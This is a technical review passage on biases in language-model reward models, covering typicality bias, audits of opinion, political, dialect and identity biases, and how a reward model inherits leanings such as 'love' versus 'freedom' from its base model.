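Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators also favour text that sounds familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like things they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. They measure how typical a response is by the probability that a pretrained language model gives it.

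One test of whether people prefer more typical responses used 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, and effects this large would almost never occur by chance.

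Equal correctness leaves other differences, however. Typical text may also be clearer or better organised, in which case the higher rating would be deserved.

*Verbalized Sampling* then models the reward as

r(x, y) = true usefulness + α · log π₀(y | x)

where α is the weight on typicality and π₀ is the starting model. If several responses are equally useful, the best possible chat model gives each one a probability proportional to its starting probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose the starting model is twice as likely to write one joke as another, equally funny one. With no typicality bias, the ratio stays at two to one. If α equals β, it becomes four to one, and if α is five times β, it becomes 64 to one.

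The figures of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used directly in this formula, because the researchers estimated them from the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. The figures are evidence that α is positive, but they can't be used to predict how much variety a chat model will lose.

Tuned chat models often repeat themselves. In the paper's illustration, a model asked five times for a coffee joke tells the same one each time. The researchers found that asking a model for several responses with their probabilities made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model for all the answers worked about as well. The gain shows that tuned models can still produce variety, but it doesn't establish that typicality bias had suppressed that variety.

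Other evidence on chat models is mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Typicality bias could explain this, but so could training that exaggerates an ordinary majority preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models instead give more varied answers than their target data.

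When a chat model's answers grow less varied, it becomes less helpful to people who want many different answers, such as a writer who keeps asking for new story ideas.

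## Whose opinions, dialects and identities do trained reward models favour?

Annotators from any background might reward long, confident or flattering answers. A reward model can also favour some people over others, by giving higher scores to one group's opinions or dialect, or to responses that mention particular identities. Researchers look for these biases by auditing trained reward models. An audit shows what a model favours, but to find out whether the labels or the base model caused the bias, researchers usually have to train reward models themselves.

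### How to audit a reward model

A reward model will score any text, so auditors can supply the responses themselves and don't need a chat model.

Researchers can take questions from an opinion survey, use a reward model to score every answer option, and compare the scores with real people's answers. Chat models often refuse such questions or give unusable answers, whereas a reward model always returns a number.

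Auditors can also make one change to a response and see whether its score changes. They might begin the blunt antibiotics answer with "I am a woman." and then with "I am a man.", or rewrite it in another dialect. The medical advice stays the same, so it can't explain a difference in reward. But the edit may change more than auditors intend, for instance by making the text sound unnatural.

In exhaustive token search, auditors ask a question that calls for a one-word answer and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the response. Because auditors don't have to choose the answers in advance, the search can uncover preferences that nobody thought to test. Single-token answers are feasible, requiring about 128,000 scores for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma, but two-token answers would require at least 16 billion.

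### Whose survey answers come closest?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven public reward models with survey respondents. The main dataset, OpinionQA, contains 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, with the answers broken down by 60 groups based on traits such as age, income, religion and political party. Elle also used PRISM, which has participants from many countries.

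Surveys produce percentages and reward models produce scores, so Elle converted the scores into shares. For a question q with answer options c,

share of c = exp(r(q, c)) / (sum of exp(r(q, c′)) over all options c′)

The reward model's alignment with a group is then

alignment = average over questions of [1 − D(model's shares, group's shares) / D_max]

where D is a distance between two sets of shares and D_max is the largest value it can take. An alignment of 1 means that the shares are identical. Most OpinionQA options have an order, such as "very good" to "very bad". For these Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and over how many steps, to match the other. For PRISM, Elle used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order.

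Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. Alignment with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the seven models. But the models tended to align more closely with the same OpinionQA groups. When Elle ranked the groups by alignment for each model, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

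Elle concludes that the reward models fitted less-educated people from the American South best. People with family incomes below $30,000 also ranked high for fit, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

Agreement between the models averaged 0.67 but varied widely by trait. The models largely agreed on the order of income groups (0.91) and party groups (0.83), but much less on education (0.42) and region (0.45), the two traits in Elle's main conclusion. Some of the figures are also crude. Citizenship, for example, has only two groups, so any two models either agree completely (1) or disagree completely (−1). Its reported average of 0.05 would result if five models put one group first and two put the other first.

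#### The scale of the rewards changes the answer

Suppose a question has two options, and a reward model scores the first 0.2 higher than the second. Elle's formula turns this into shares of 55% and 45%. The model's alignment is 0.95 with a group that splits 60–40 and 0.65 with a group that splits 90–10. Multiplying every reward by ten keeps the options in the same order but changes the shares to 88% and 12%. The model's alignment is then 0.72 with the first group and 0.98 with the second, so it now appears to represent the second group better.

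In principle, the Bradley-Terry loss ties the scale of a reward model's scores to the log odds among annotators, but in practice the scale varies widely between models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored the same one-word answers with ten other reward models. The scores' variance was about 12 in one model and below 0.001 in another. For two options one standard deviation apart, Elle's formula would give the better option 97% in the first model and at most 51% in the second.

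Developers can cancel differences in scale by changing β, so the scale need not affect training. However, it does affect Elle's alignment scores and can change how the groups rank.

A narrow range of scores might explain the main result. A reward model with such a range gives every option a similar share, so it will look closest to the groups whose answers are most evenly divided. If less-educated respondents spread their answers more widely than others, they would rank closest to the models even if the models didn't favour their opinions. Elle could test this by ranking the groups against a hypothetical model that scores every option equally.

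Elle's argument that training depends only on how a reward model ranks responses holds when developers pick the highest-scoring response, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

The seven reward models date from about 2023, so the results may not apply to newer ones. The seven also differ in training data, base model and size, and Elle did not train any new models, so the study can't attribute the pattern to either the labels or the base models.

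### How can reward models also lean left?

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that three public reward models all scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones, which seems to conflict with Elle's result. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the statements in 13,855 pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement says that investing in clean energy creates jobs, and the right-leaning one says that subsidies for it waste taxpayers' money.

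The political lean varied by topic. In a regression on the three models' rewards, left-leaning statements about climate change scored about 1.4 points higher than right-leaning ones, while right-leaning statements about taxation scored about 0.1 points higher than left-leaning ones. The three models score on different scales, so the direction of these differences is more informative than their size.

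#### Reward models trained only on true and false statements

The three public reward models were trained on human preference data, which might explain their lean. To remove that influence, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models on pairs of true and false statements. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of models that were only pretrained. The four datasets covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday facts written by language models.

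The datasets contained very little political material, and the researchers removed what they found. Even so, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset scored left-leaning statements higher on average. The lean was usually stronger in larger models.

Style could explain this lean if false statements and right-leaning statements both used more words like "not", because a reward model could then link the two. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model whose only input was sequences of up to three words. Its lean resembled the Pythia models' lean on the everyday facts but not on the other three datasets, so style probably explains little of the overall pattern.

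Annotators' preferences can't explain the left-leaning bias in these reward models, because the researchers trained them without preference labels. The cause could be something subtler in the truthfulness data, or an association between factual claims and left-leaning views that Pythia learned in pretraining. Fulay and colleagues leave the question open, though training the same models on shuffled true and false labels would help to answer it. For the three public reward models, the study can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the base model.

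#### Why both results can hold

The two studies have one reward model in common, UltraRM-13B, so their different choices of model can't be the whole explanation. They also measured different things. Fulay and colleagues tested which of two opposed statements scores higher, while Elle tested which group's distribution of answers is closest to the model's.

Suppose a reward model assigns 60% to the left-leaning answer to a question. Liberals choose that answer 95% of the time, conservatives 15% and people without a degree 55%. The model leans left, but it is closest to the people without a degree, who are almost evenly divided. Elle's finding that people with more extreme political views ranked poorly is consistent with this.

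Southerners and people with less education include supporters of every party, so region and education are not the same as politics. OpinionQA's questions also go well beyond party politics, covering subjects such as science and personal relationships.

### Stereotypes, and attempts to steer the scores

Elle also tested the seven reward models on two collections of questions about stereotypes. In BBQ, a typical item describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The options are the Muslim, the Christian and "unknown". Some versions add evidence that answers the question, and in the rest "unknown" is correct. Each StereoSet item offers a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype and an unrelated one. Elle treated the highest-scoring option as the reward model's choice.

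The models had no common pattern. Beaver, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, never chose "unknown" in BBQ. When Elle removed that option, it chose the correct answer only 45% of the time, worse than guessing, and the stereotyped answer 55% of the time. UltraRM-13B did well on BBQ but preferred the stereotyped sentences in StereoSet for every demographic group. StereoSet has no "unknown" option, so a reward model that scores well on BBQ may still favour stereotypes when it can't choose "unknown".

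Beaver and two smaller models chose the unrelated StereoSet sentence about as often as the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped ones. Elle suspects that smaller reward models may be unable to understand stereotypes, in which case their even-handed results would be weak evidence of fairness.

Elle tried to steer reward models towards a target group's preferences with prompts that included a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question that revealed the person's group. Most of the models matched the target group better without these additions. The differences were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15. On StereoSet, the additions made Beaver and one other model more likely to choose stereotyped sentences and a third model less likely. These results, like the survey results, cannot be traced to labels or base models.

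### Dialect

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) examined in *Rejected Dialects* how 17 reward models treat African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that Black people speak in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse response, and used fixed rules to translate the prompts and responses into African American Language. Some rules change grammar, so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and others change spelling to reflect pronunciation.

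All 17 reward models picked the better response less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7. The drop was statistically significant in 12 models. For a question about a PIN, one model gave the higher score to a refusal in the original wording, but to a response that stated the PIN as "1234" in the translated version.

The reward models also scored the translated responses lower overall than the originals, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Gaps this large can occur with only a modest fall in accuracy, because lowering both responses in a comparison equally doesn't change which one scores higher. The gaps matter more when a chat model could answer in either dialect.

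#### Human-written text gives a different result

Mire and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets. In each pair, one text was written or spoken in African American Language, and the other was someone else's translation of it into White Mainstream English, the researchers' term for standard American English. Six reward models significantly favoured the mainstream versions, nine favoured the African American Language versions and two showed no significant difference.

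The tweets are not an ideal test either, because they don't resemble chat responses and the reward models scored them without a prompt. In the rule-based translations, the reward models may partly have been penalising odd spelling. Students who spoke African American Language rated text translated with the spelling rules at only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and one translated response contains "uploat" for "upload". A comparison with mainstream text that contains as many invented misspellings would help to separate the effect of odd spelling from that of dialect.

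#### Which dialect should the answer use?

When prompts were translated into African American Language, all 17 reward models scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in the same dialect as the prompt, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training on these rewards would therefore push a chat model towards mainstream English, even when the user writes in African American Language.

Some users may want this. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used their dialect less desirable than one that used standard English. Lower accuracy is harder to defend, because it means the reward model is worse at recognising a good answer.

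Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference datasets and suggest that this partly explains the difference in scores. They did not train a reward model on more of it, and pretraining text could have the same shortage, so the difference can't be attributed to either the preference data or the base model.

### Identities placed before a response

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models, which let them vary the dataset and the base model separately. Most of their data came from Reddit advice forums. These datasets treat the comment with more upvotes as the preferred one, so the labels come from forum users rather than paid annotators.

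After training, the researchers put short statements of identity in front of two copies of the same response and recorded which copy the reward model chose. A reward model that ignored the statements would choose each copy half the time. Llama 2 7B, which was only pretrained before the researchers trained it on a legal advice forum, gave these results:

| Statement before one copy | Statement before the other copy | How often the first copy won |
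|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | none | 98.8% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 90.5% |
| "I am black." | none | 99.4% |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | 79.4% |

These win rates could reflect tiny differences in score between identical answers, so the researchers also added the statements to pairs of different responses. Without the statements, the reward model agreed with the voters on 79% of pairs. Agreement fell by 18 percentage points when "I am a woman." preceded only the worse response, and by 15 points when "I am black." did. An irrelevant sentence could therefore outweigh the quality of the legal advice in a minority of cases.

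With Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the order changed. Responses with no statement beat those with either gender statement, and "I am white" usually beat "I am black". Kumar and colleagues suggest that claims to be human look out of place in responses written by a language model. That could explain why responses with no statement won, but not why "I am white" usually beat "I am black", since both claims are equally out of place.

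#### Does the dataset or the base model set the direction?

The researchers then trained seven language models on the same Reddit data. Six had only been pretrained, and one, Flan-T5-Large, had already been instruction-tuned. For comparison, they asked each model, before any reward training, which of two responses was better.

The original models favoured different identities. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly favoured "white" over "Hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, the models favoured "woman" over "man" and "black" over the other racial identities, though the results for race were less consistent than those for gender.

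This is the most direct evidence in any of these audits of where the bias comes from, and it points to the training dataset as the main source of its direction. The comparison is imperfect because asking a language model for its choice is a different test from reading a reward. The result also doesn't show that Reddit voters favoured women or Black people. A dataset contains comments as well as votes, and the reward models may have learned that comments with a personal opening tend to do well. That would fit the low scores of comments with no statement, but it wouldn't explain the gap between "woman" and "man".

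### Every possible one-word answer

Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every token as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

The lowest scores went mostly to slurs, words for violence and fragments of computer code. But "blacks" was near the bottom for one reward model and "homosexuals" for another, each about 2.8 standard deviations below that model's average score.

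A low score does not necessarily mean that the reward model treats the group as bad. The researchers used an optimisation method to search for the two- and three-token answers that one of the models scored lowest. "Jews" appeared in these answers whether the question asked for the greatest thing or the worst thing. If the reward reflected hostility to Jewish people, the word should have scored well as an answer to the question about the worst thing. The pattern looks more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all.

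Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness data leads reward models to give identity terms low scores. If these terms appear mostly in offensive responses that annotators reject, a reward model may learn to penalize the terms themselves, as some hate-speech detectors do. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining a reward model without those examples.

#### Comparison with people's rankings

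The researchers next compared the rewards with rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items, which can be things, people or concepts, and choose which they rank higher. The site had collected about 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users. Among roughly 7,500 items, users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. "Human sexual activity" was 45th for users and 5,913th for the models.

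Overall, users and reward models agreed moderately. Their average Kendall correlation was 0.29, meaning they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Between two reward models, the average was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not, so their ranking is a useful comparison but not a standard of correctness.

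#### Common words and the wording of the question

When the question asked for the best thing ever, all ten reward models tended to score more common words higher. Common words are also more positive on average, and after the researchers controlled for that, the effect remained significant in only two models. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the effect remained significant in eight models after the same control. Annotators' liking for familiar text could produce this pattern, but so could word probabilities that the reward models kept from pretraining.

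The question's wording also affected which words the reward models distinguished most sharply. Eight of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones when the question asked for the greatest thing, and five did the reverse when it asked for the worst thing. Christian and colleagues infer that asking annotators only which response is better, never which is worse, may leave reward models poor at telling bad responses apart. They did not test this by training reward models on both kinds of label.

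Chat models also rarely write one-word answers, so the low reward for "homosexuals" would change little in training. A similar penalty on a long, useful answer about gay people's health would matter much more, but this experiment did not test for one.

The ten reward models differ in training data, developer and base model. A statistical comparison suggested that the base model explains some of the differences between their rankings, but it can't show whether the low scores for identity terms came from the base model or from the labels.

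## What does a reward model inherit from the language model it is built on?

Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs can rank the same responses differently because they started as different language models. In 2026, Christian and colleagues traced one such difference in finished reward models back to the pretrained language models they were built on.

A leaning could survive the conversion through the language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its network produces from a text. The new reward layer usually starts from random numbers, but developers keep the rest of the network, and its hidden states are the reward layer's only input. Suppose annotators prefer inspiring answers, and in one language model the hidden states for the word "freedom" are close to those for an inspiring answer. The word could then score highly even if no preference pair contains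 it. With another language model, the same pairs might raise the score of "love" instead. This route is plausible, but Christian and colleagues leave the exact mechanism to future research on the network's internals.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how much the kept part matters. Its reward models were built on an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2B. When the original network was frozen and only a new output layer was trained, the reward model predicted 63.9% of unseen choices after 40,000 preference pairs and 63.8% after 400,000. When training could also change the hidden states, the same increase in data raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.1%. Ten times as many labels did not improve the frozen version's accuracy, so its hidden states must have limited what it could learn from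 the labels.

### "Love" and "freedom"

In 2025, Christian and colleagues compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. They had each model score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The model built on Gemma 2 2B gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and also scored "wonder" and "hope" highly. The one built on Llama 3.2 3B scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" near the top.

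Two favourite words could be a coincidence, so the 2026 paper used a word list that psychologists had compiled and validated. The list covers two dimensions of value, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships with others.

The researchers recorded how each of ten public reward models, six built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2, ranked 263 of these words as answers to 54 questions. Half the questions asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes of wording such as "in the world" in place of "ever". Ranks can be compared across reward models even though the models score on very different scales.

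On the positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative questions. This suggests that the rankings depend on the question, because a reward model that gave "love" a high score regardless of the question would also rank it highly as the worst thing.

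Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was 0.40 to 0.43, so the two families overlap a great deal. If the ranks in both families followed bell curves of equal width, a random rank from the family that favours a type of word would be more favourable than one from the other family about 61 or 62% of the time.

The Llama-based models favored agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of about 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while those of the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words.

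A second word list, drawn from a theory of moral intuitions, gave less consistent results. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care clearly reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. Those scores may depend more on the words themselves than on any moral judgement.

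The ten models are not a controlled sample, so size or training data could explain part of the difference. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, and several of the models share a developer.

#### What the 27% figure measures

Christian and colleagues calculated how similarly each pair of the ten reward models ranked the vocabulary, then tested whether pairs with the same base model were more alike. In their 2025 data, sharing a base model, considered alone, accounted for 27% of the variation in these similarities. This does not mean that 27% of a response's score comes from the base model.

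The share also shrinks when the analysis includes other factors. When the 2025 analysis put base model, developer, number of parameters and RewardBench leaderboard rank in one regression, the base model's effect was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In a regression with only two factors, the coefficient was 0.69 for similar leaderboard ranks and 0.05 for a shared base model.

That adjustment may remove too much, though. Three of the Gemma-based models ranked second, third and fifth, above every Llama-based model, so a model's leaderboard rank partly indicates which base model it uses. Ten reward models are too few to separate the effect of rank from that of the base model.

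### The split exists before reward training

If reward models inherit the difference, it should already be present in the language models they start from. Christian and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same questions and ranked 82 nouns from the agency and communion list by the probability each model gave them as answers. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal on negative questions. The versions that were only pretrained did too, so instruction tuning can't be the only source.

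This places the difference in the pretrained weights but doesn't trace it to any particular text. The researchers did not vary the pretraining data, and the two language models also differ in size and vocabulary.

#### The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama

A list of agency and communion words can't reveal whether some other contrast is larger. To search the whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as a reward. They used the implicit reward from DPO, which for a starting model π₁ and a tuned model π₂ is

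r(x, y) = β · log[π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)]

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. As before, β is the weight of the KL penalty, although Christian and colleagues sometimes use the letter for its inverse.

In DPO, π₁ is the chat model's starting point, but the algebra works for any two models that give every response nonzero probability, even if neither was trained from the other. For example, it can describe the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

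In practice the raw log ratio is misleading because it ignores how likely either model is to write a token. Suppose the first model gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.05 and the second gives it 0.60, while the probability of a fragment of computer code rises from one in a billion to one in a million. The fragment gets the higher implicit reward because its probability grew a thousandfold and that of "Freedom" only twelvefold, even though neither model is likely to answer with the fragment.

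Christian and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

mixture-weighted score = ½(π₁ + π₂) · log(π₂/π₁)

| Token | First model | Second model | Log ratio | Mixture-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.48 | 0.81 |
| Code fragment | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.0000035 |

The weighted score shows which tokens account for most of the visible difference between the two models' answers. After weighting, the score is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other.

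To check that the mixture-weighted score detects real changes, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition". They then compared the fine-tuned model with the original on held-out questions. Four of the eight measures tested, including the mixture-weighted score, ranked all ten words in the top ten. When the prompt format differed from the one used in training, the mixture-weighted score tied with one other measure for the best result. The researchers chose the mixture-weighted score because swapping the two models only reverses its sign.

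In the comparison between the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, where higher scores lean toward Llama, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 shared tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a pair of asterisks used for bold text. The search didn't use the word lists, so it is good evidence that "freedom" against "love" is one of the largest differences between the two models' answers to this question. "Friend", probably the start of "Friendship", doesn't fit the pattern, since it scored sixth highest.

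The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models in their study, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap usually grew with model size. The gap can grow just because a larger model gives the same favourite answer more consistently, so it doesn't necessarily show that larger models have stronger leanings. For example, if a small Gemma model answers "Love" 60% of the time, a large one does so 95% of the time, and Llama stays at 5%, the score for "Love" moves from −0.81 to −1.47.

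### Training on identical data

Public reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same preference pairs with the same settings. Some runs used the Skywork dataset, which has about 77,000 pairs, and others used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a larger collection called Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and had it score the tokens in its vocabulary as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever.

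When both reward models were trained on the Skywork data, the gap between them was widest at the first measurement. It narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps but did not close. The two models moved towards each other from opposite directions. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered those for "accuracy" and "decision".

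In the Unified Feedback runs, training on more preference pairs shrank the gap, and removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs. Switching between datasets made little difference. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, but the extra steps alone probably don't explain the smaller gap, because the gap in the Skywork run barely changed over the second half of training.

Training on more preference labels can weaken a bias that a reward model inherited from its base model. But if the extra labels come from an unrepresentative pool of annotators, they may only replace that bias with the annotators' own.

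#### Where 100,000 pairs were not enough

The figure of 100,000 does not apply to every base model. In an exploratory extension, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. The gap between Qwen and Llama did not narrow during Skywork training, and it remained after 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback. The researchers did not report whether Qwen's own word probabilities lean the same way, which would have tested the link from language model to reward model in a third family.

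The gap can also persist after training on much more data. Yang and colleagues trained the two reward models behind the original contrast between "love" and "freedom" on about 632,000 pairs and then on Skywork, and the models still differ strikingly on agency and communion.

Yang and colleagues kept the language model's word-predicting layer alongside the new reward layer and trained the network on both tasks, so that its hidden states would remain useful for writing text. This improved accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons. After training on 400,000 preference pairs, a Gemma-based reward model scored 79.8% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 73.4% for ordinary training.

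Christian and colleagues point out that preserving the hidden states may also preserve the leanings in them. They did not train matching models without the extra task, so it is unclear whether an ordinary reward model would keep the gap after training on 632,000 pairs. If they are right, the technique that makes a reward model more accurate on new material also makes it harder to free from its base model's leanings.

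The training method also affects whether a chat model keeps an earlier bias. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that DPO on balanced data left a model's earlier political leaning largely in place, while a second round of supervised fine-tuning removed it. However, they had created that leaning through fine-tuning, so it may not behave like one learned in pretraining.

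#### How far the controlled runs can be trusted

The controlled runs are good evidence that a base model can change a reward model's scores even when the labels are identical. It is less certain how large the effect is and how long it lasts, because each combination of base model and dataset seems to have been run only once, and the measurements during training all use one question.

Christian and colleagues also trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might remove more of the base model's leaning, but they did not compare the two methods.

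Some of the scores are hard to interpret as values. After Skywork training, the highest-scoring token for the Llama-based model was "groot", followed by "LOVE". For the Qwen-based model it was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of "MERCHANTABILITY", a legal term that appears in software licences. Preference pairs rarely contain one-word answers, so the labels provide little training signal for scoring them. The base model may therefore influence these scores more than it influences the scores of ordinary chat responses.

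As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated or directly challenged the agency and communion experiments. The nearest support comes from chat models. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen and Llama models tuned on the same feedback kept different balances between being informative and being kind.

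### From single words to whole answers

In the bakery example, a reward model that leans towards agency might give higher scores to advice about independence and ambition, and one that leans towards communion to advice about the family that depends on the salary. Christian and colleagues did not test answers like these. Their 2025 search for high-scoring multi-token answers found words similar to the single-token results, which they describe as preliminary evidence that the pattern extends to longer text.

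They also did not train a chat model on any of the rewards. They infer an effect on chat models from the highest-scoring words, but the size of that effect depends on the gaps between rewards, which ranks don't show.

In *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to the RewardBench test, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) examined whether reward models favour text written by their own base models, as some language models do when they act as judges. They collected whole answers to 977 prompts from eight chat models and had reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu rank the answers to each prompt. Tulu is a family of chat models that the Allen Institute for AI tuned from Llama.

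To control for answer quality, Malik and colleagues compared how different reward models ranked the answers of each of the eight chat models. Reward models built on Qwen, Llama and Tulu ranked answers from their own family higher than other reward models did. The differences were small but statistically significant.

The preference for a reward model's own family remained when Malik and colleagues looked at each training dataset separately. Separating the datasets matters because one of them included answers written by Tulu, which could have caused the pattern. Reward models trained on that dataset ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork did.

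The result shows that the base model affects the scores of ordinary answers as well as single words, but the reward models may favour their model family's phrasing and layout rather than its values or opinions. Formatting is a serious possibility, since bold-text asterisks separated Gemma from Llama even more sharply than "Love" did.

#### Reward models inherit skills too

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models from different starting points on the same combination of preference datasets. For each base model they reported the best result from several training settings, as scores out of 100:

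| Base model | Average of six areas | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, only pretrained | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, only pretrained | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

The reward model built on the instruction-tuned Qwen model scored higher on maths than the one built on the instruction-tuned Llama model, and higher even than reward models built on Llama models ten times as large. But the instruction-tuned Llama model produced a reward model that scored nearly ten points higher on safety. The two had almost the same average score, so a developer who compared only averages would miss the safety gap.

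Instruction tuning improved the average for both families, which suggests that reward models inherit from this stage as well as from pretraining. But a newer base model doesn't always make a better reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reward models built on Qwen3 reasoning models were consistently less accurate than those built on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

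These scores measure accuracy, and a reward model can be accurate on such tests while favouring agency or communion on questions that have no correct answer. Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model is a choice about values as well as performance. Their evidence supports this for reward models, but they examined only three model families and a few dimensions of value.

Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked less well when the reward model and the chat model came from different lineages, which also gives developers a practical reason to build both from the same language model. But a bias in that shared model can then enter the formula for the tuned chat model twice, through the starting probabilities and through the reward. The KL penalty can't correct this, because it pulls the chat model back towards a starting point with the same bias.

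## Does a chat model change when the annotators or the base model change?

A bias in a reward model affects users only if it changes the chat model's answers. Researchers have tested for such changes by altering one part of training, retraining and comparing the resulting chat models. They have varied the annotators, the mix of opinions in the labels and the base model. Each change made some difference to the chat model, but few of these experiments used a learned reward model.

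### Tuning models on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five prompt-response pairs and rated each response on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality. The ratings covered 1,761 pairs, with about three raters per pair.

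The prompts and responses were unlike everyday chat. The researchers took gender-related prompts from safety and bias tests. One prompt asks why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid, and the response accepts the premise. An "uncensored" model, which lacks the usual safety training, wrote the responses. For some responses, the researchers told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Men and women, or liberals and conservatives, may well disagree more about such responses than about ordinary ones.

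#### What "18% less toxic" means

Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. The figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82 in a regression that held age, country, politics and ethnicity constant. At that ratio, if 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 35% of comparable men would agree.

The other percentages need the same conversion. The odds ratio for emotional awareness was 1.44 for Black participants compared with White participants, and 1.27 for conservatives compared with liberals. If 40% of each comparison group called a response emotionally aware, about 49% of Black participants and 46% of conservatives would. The abstract reports 27.9% for conservatives on emotional awareness, but that figure is for sensitivity.

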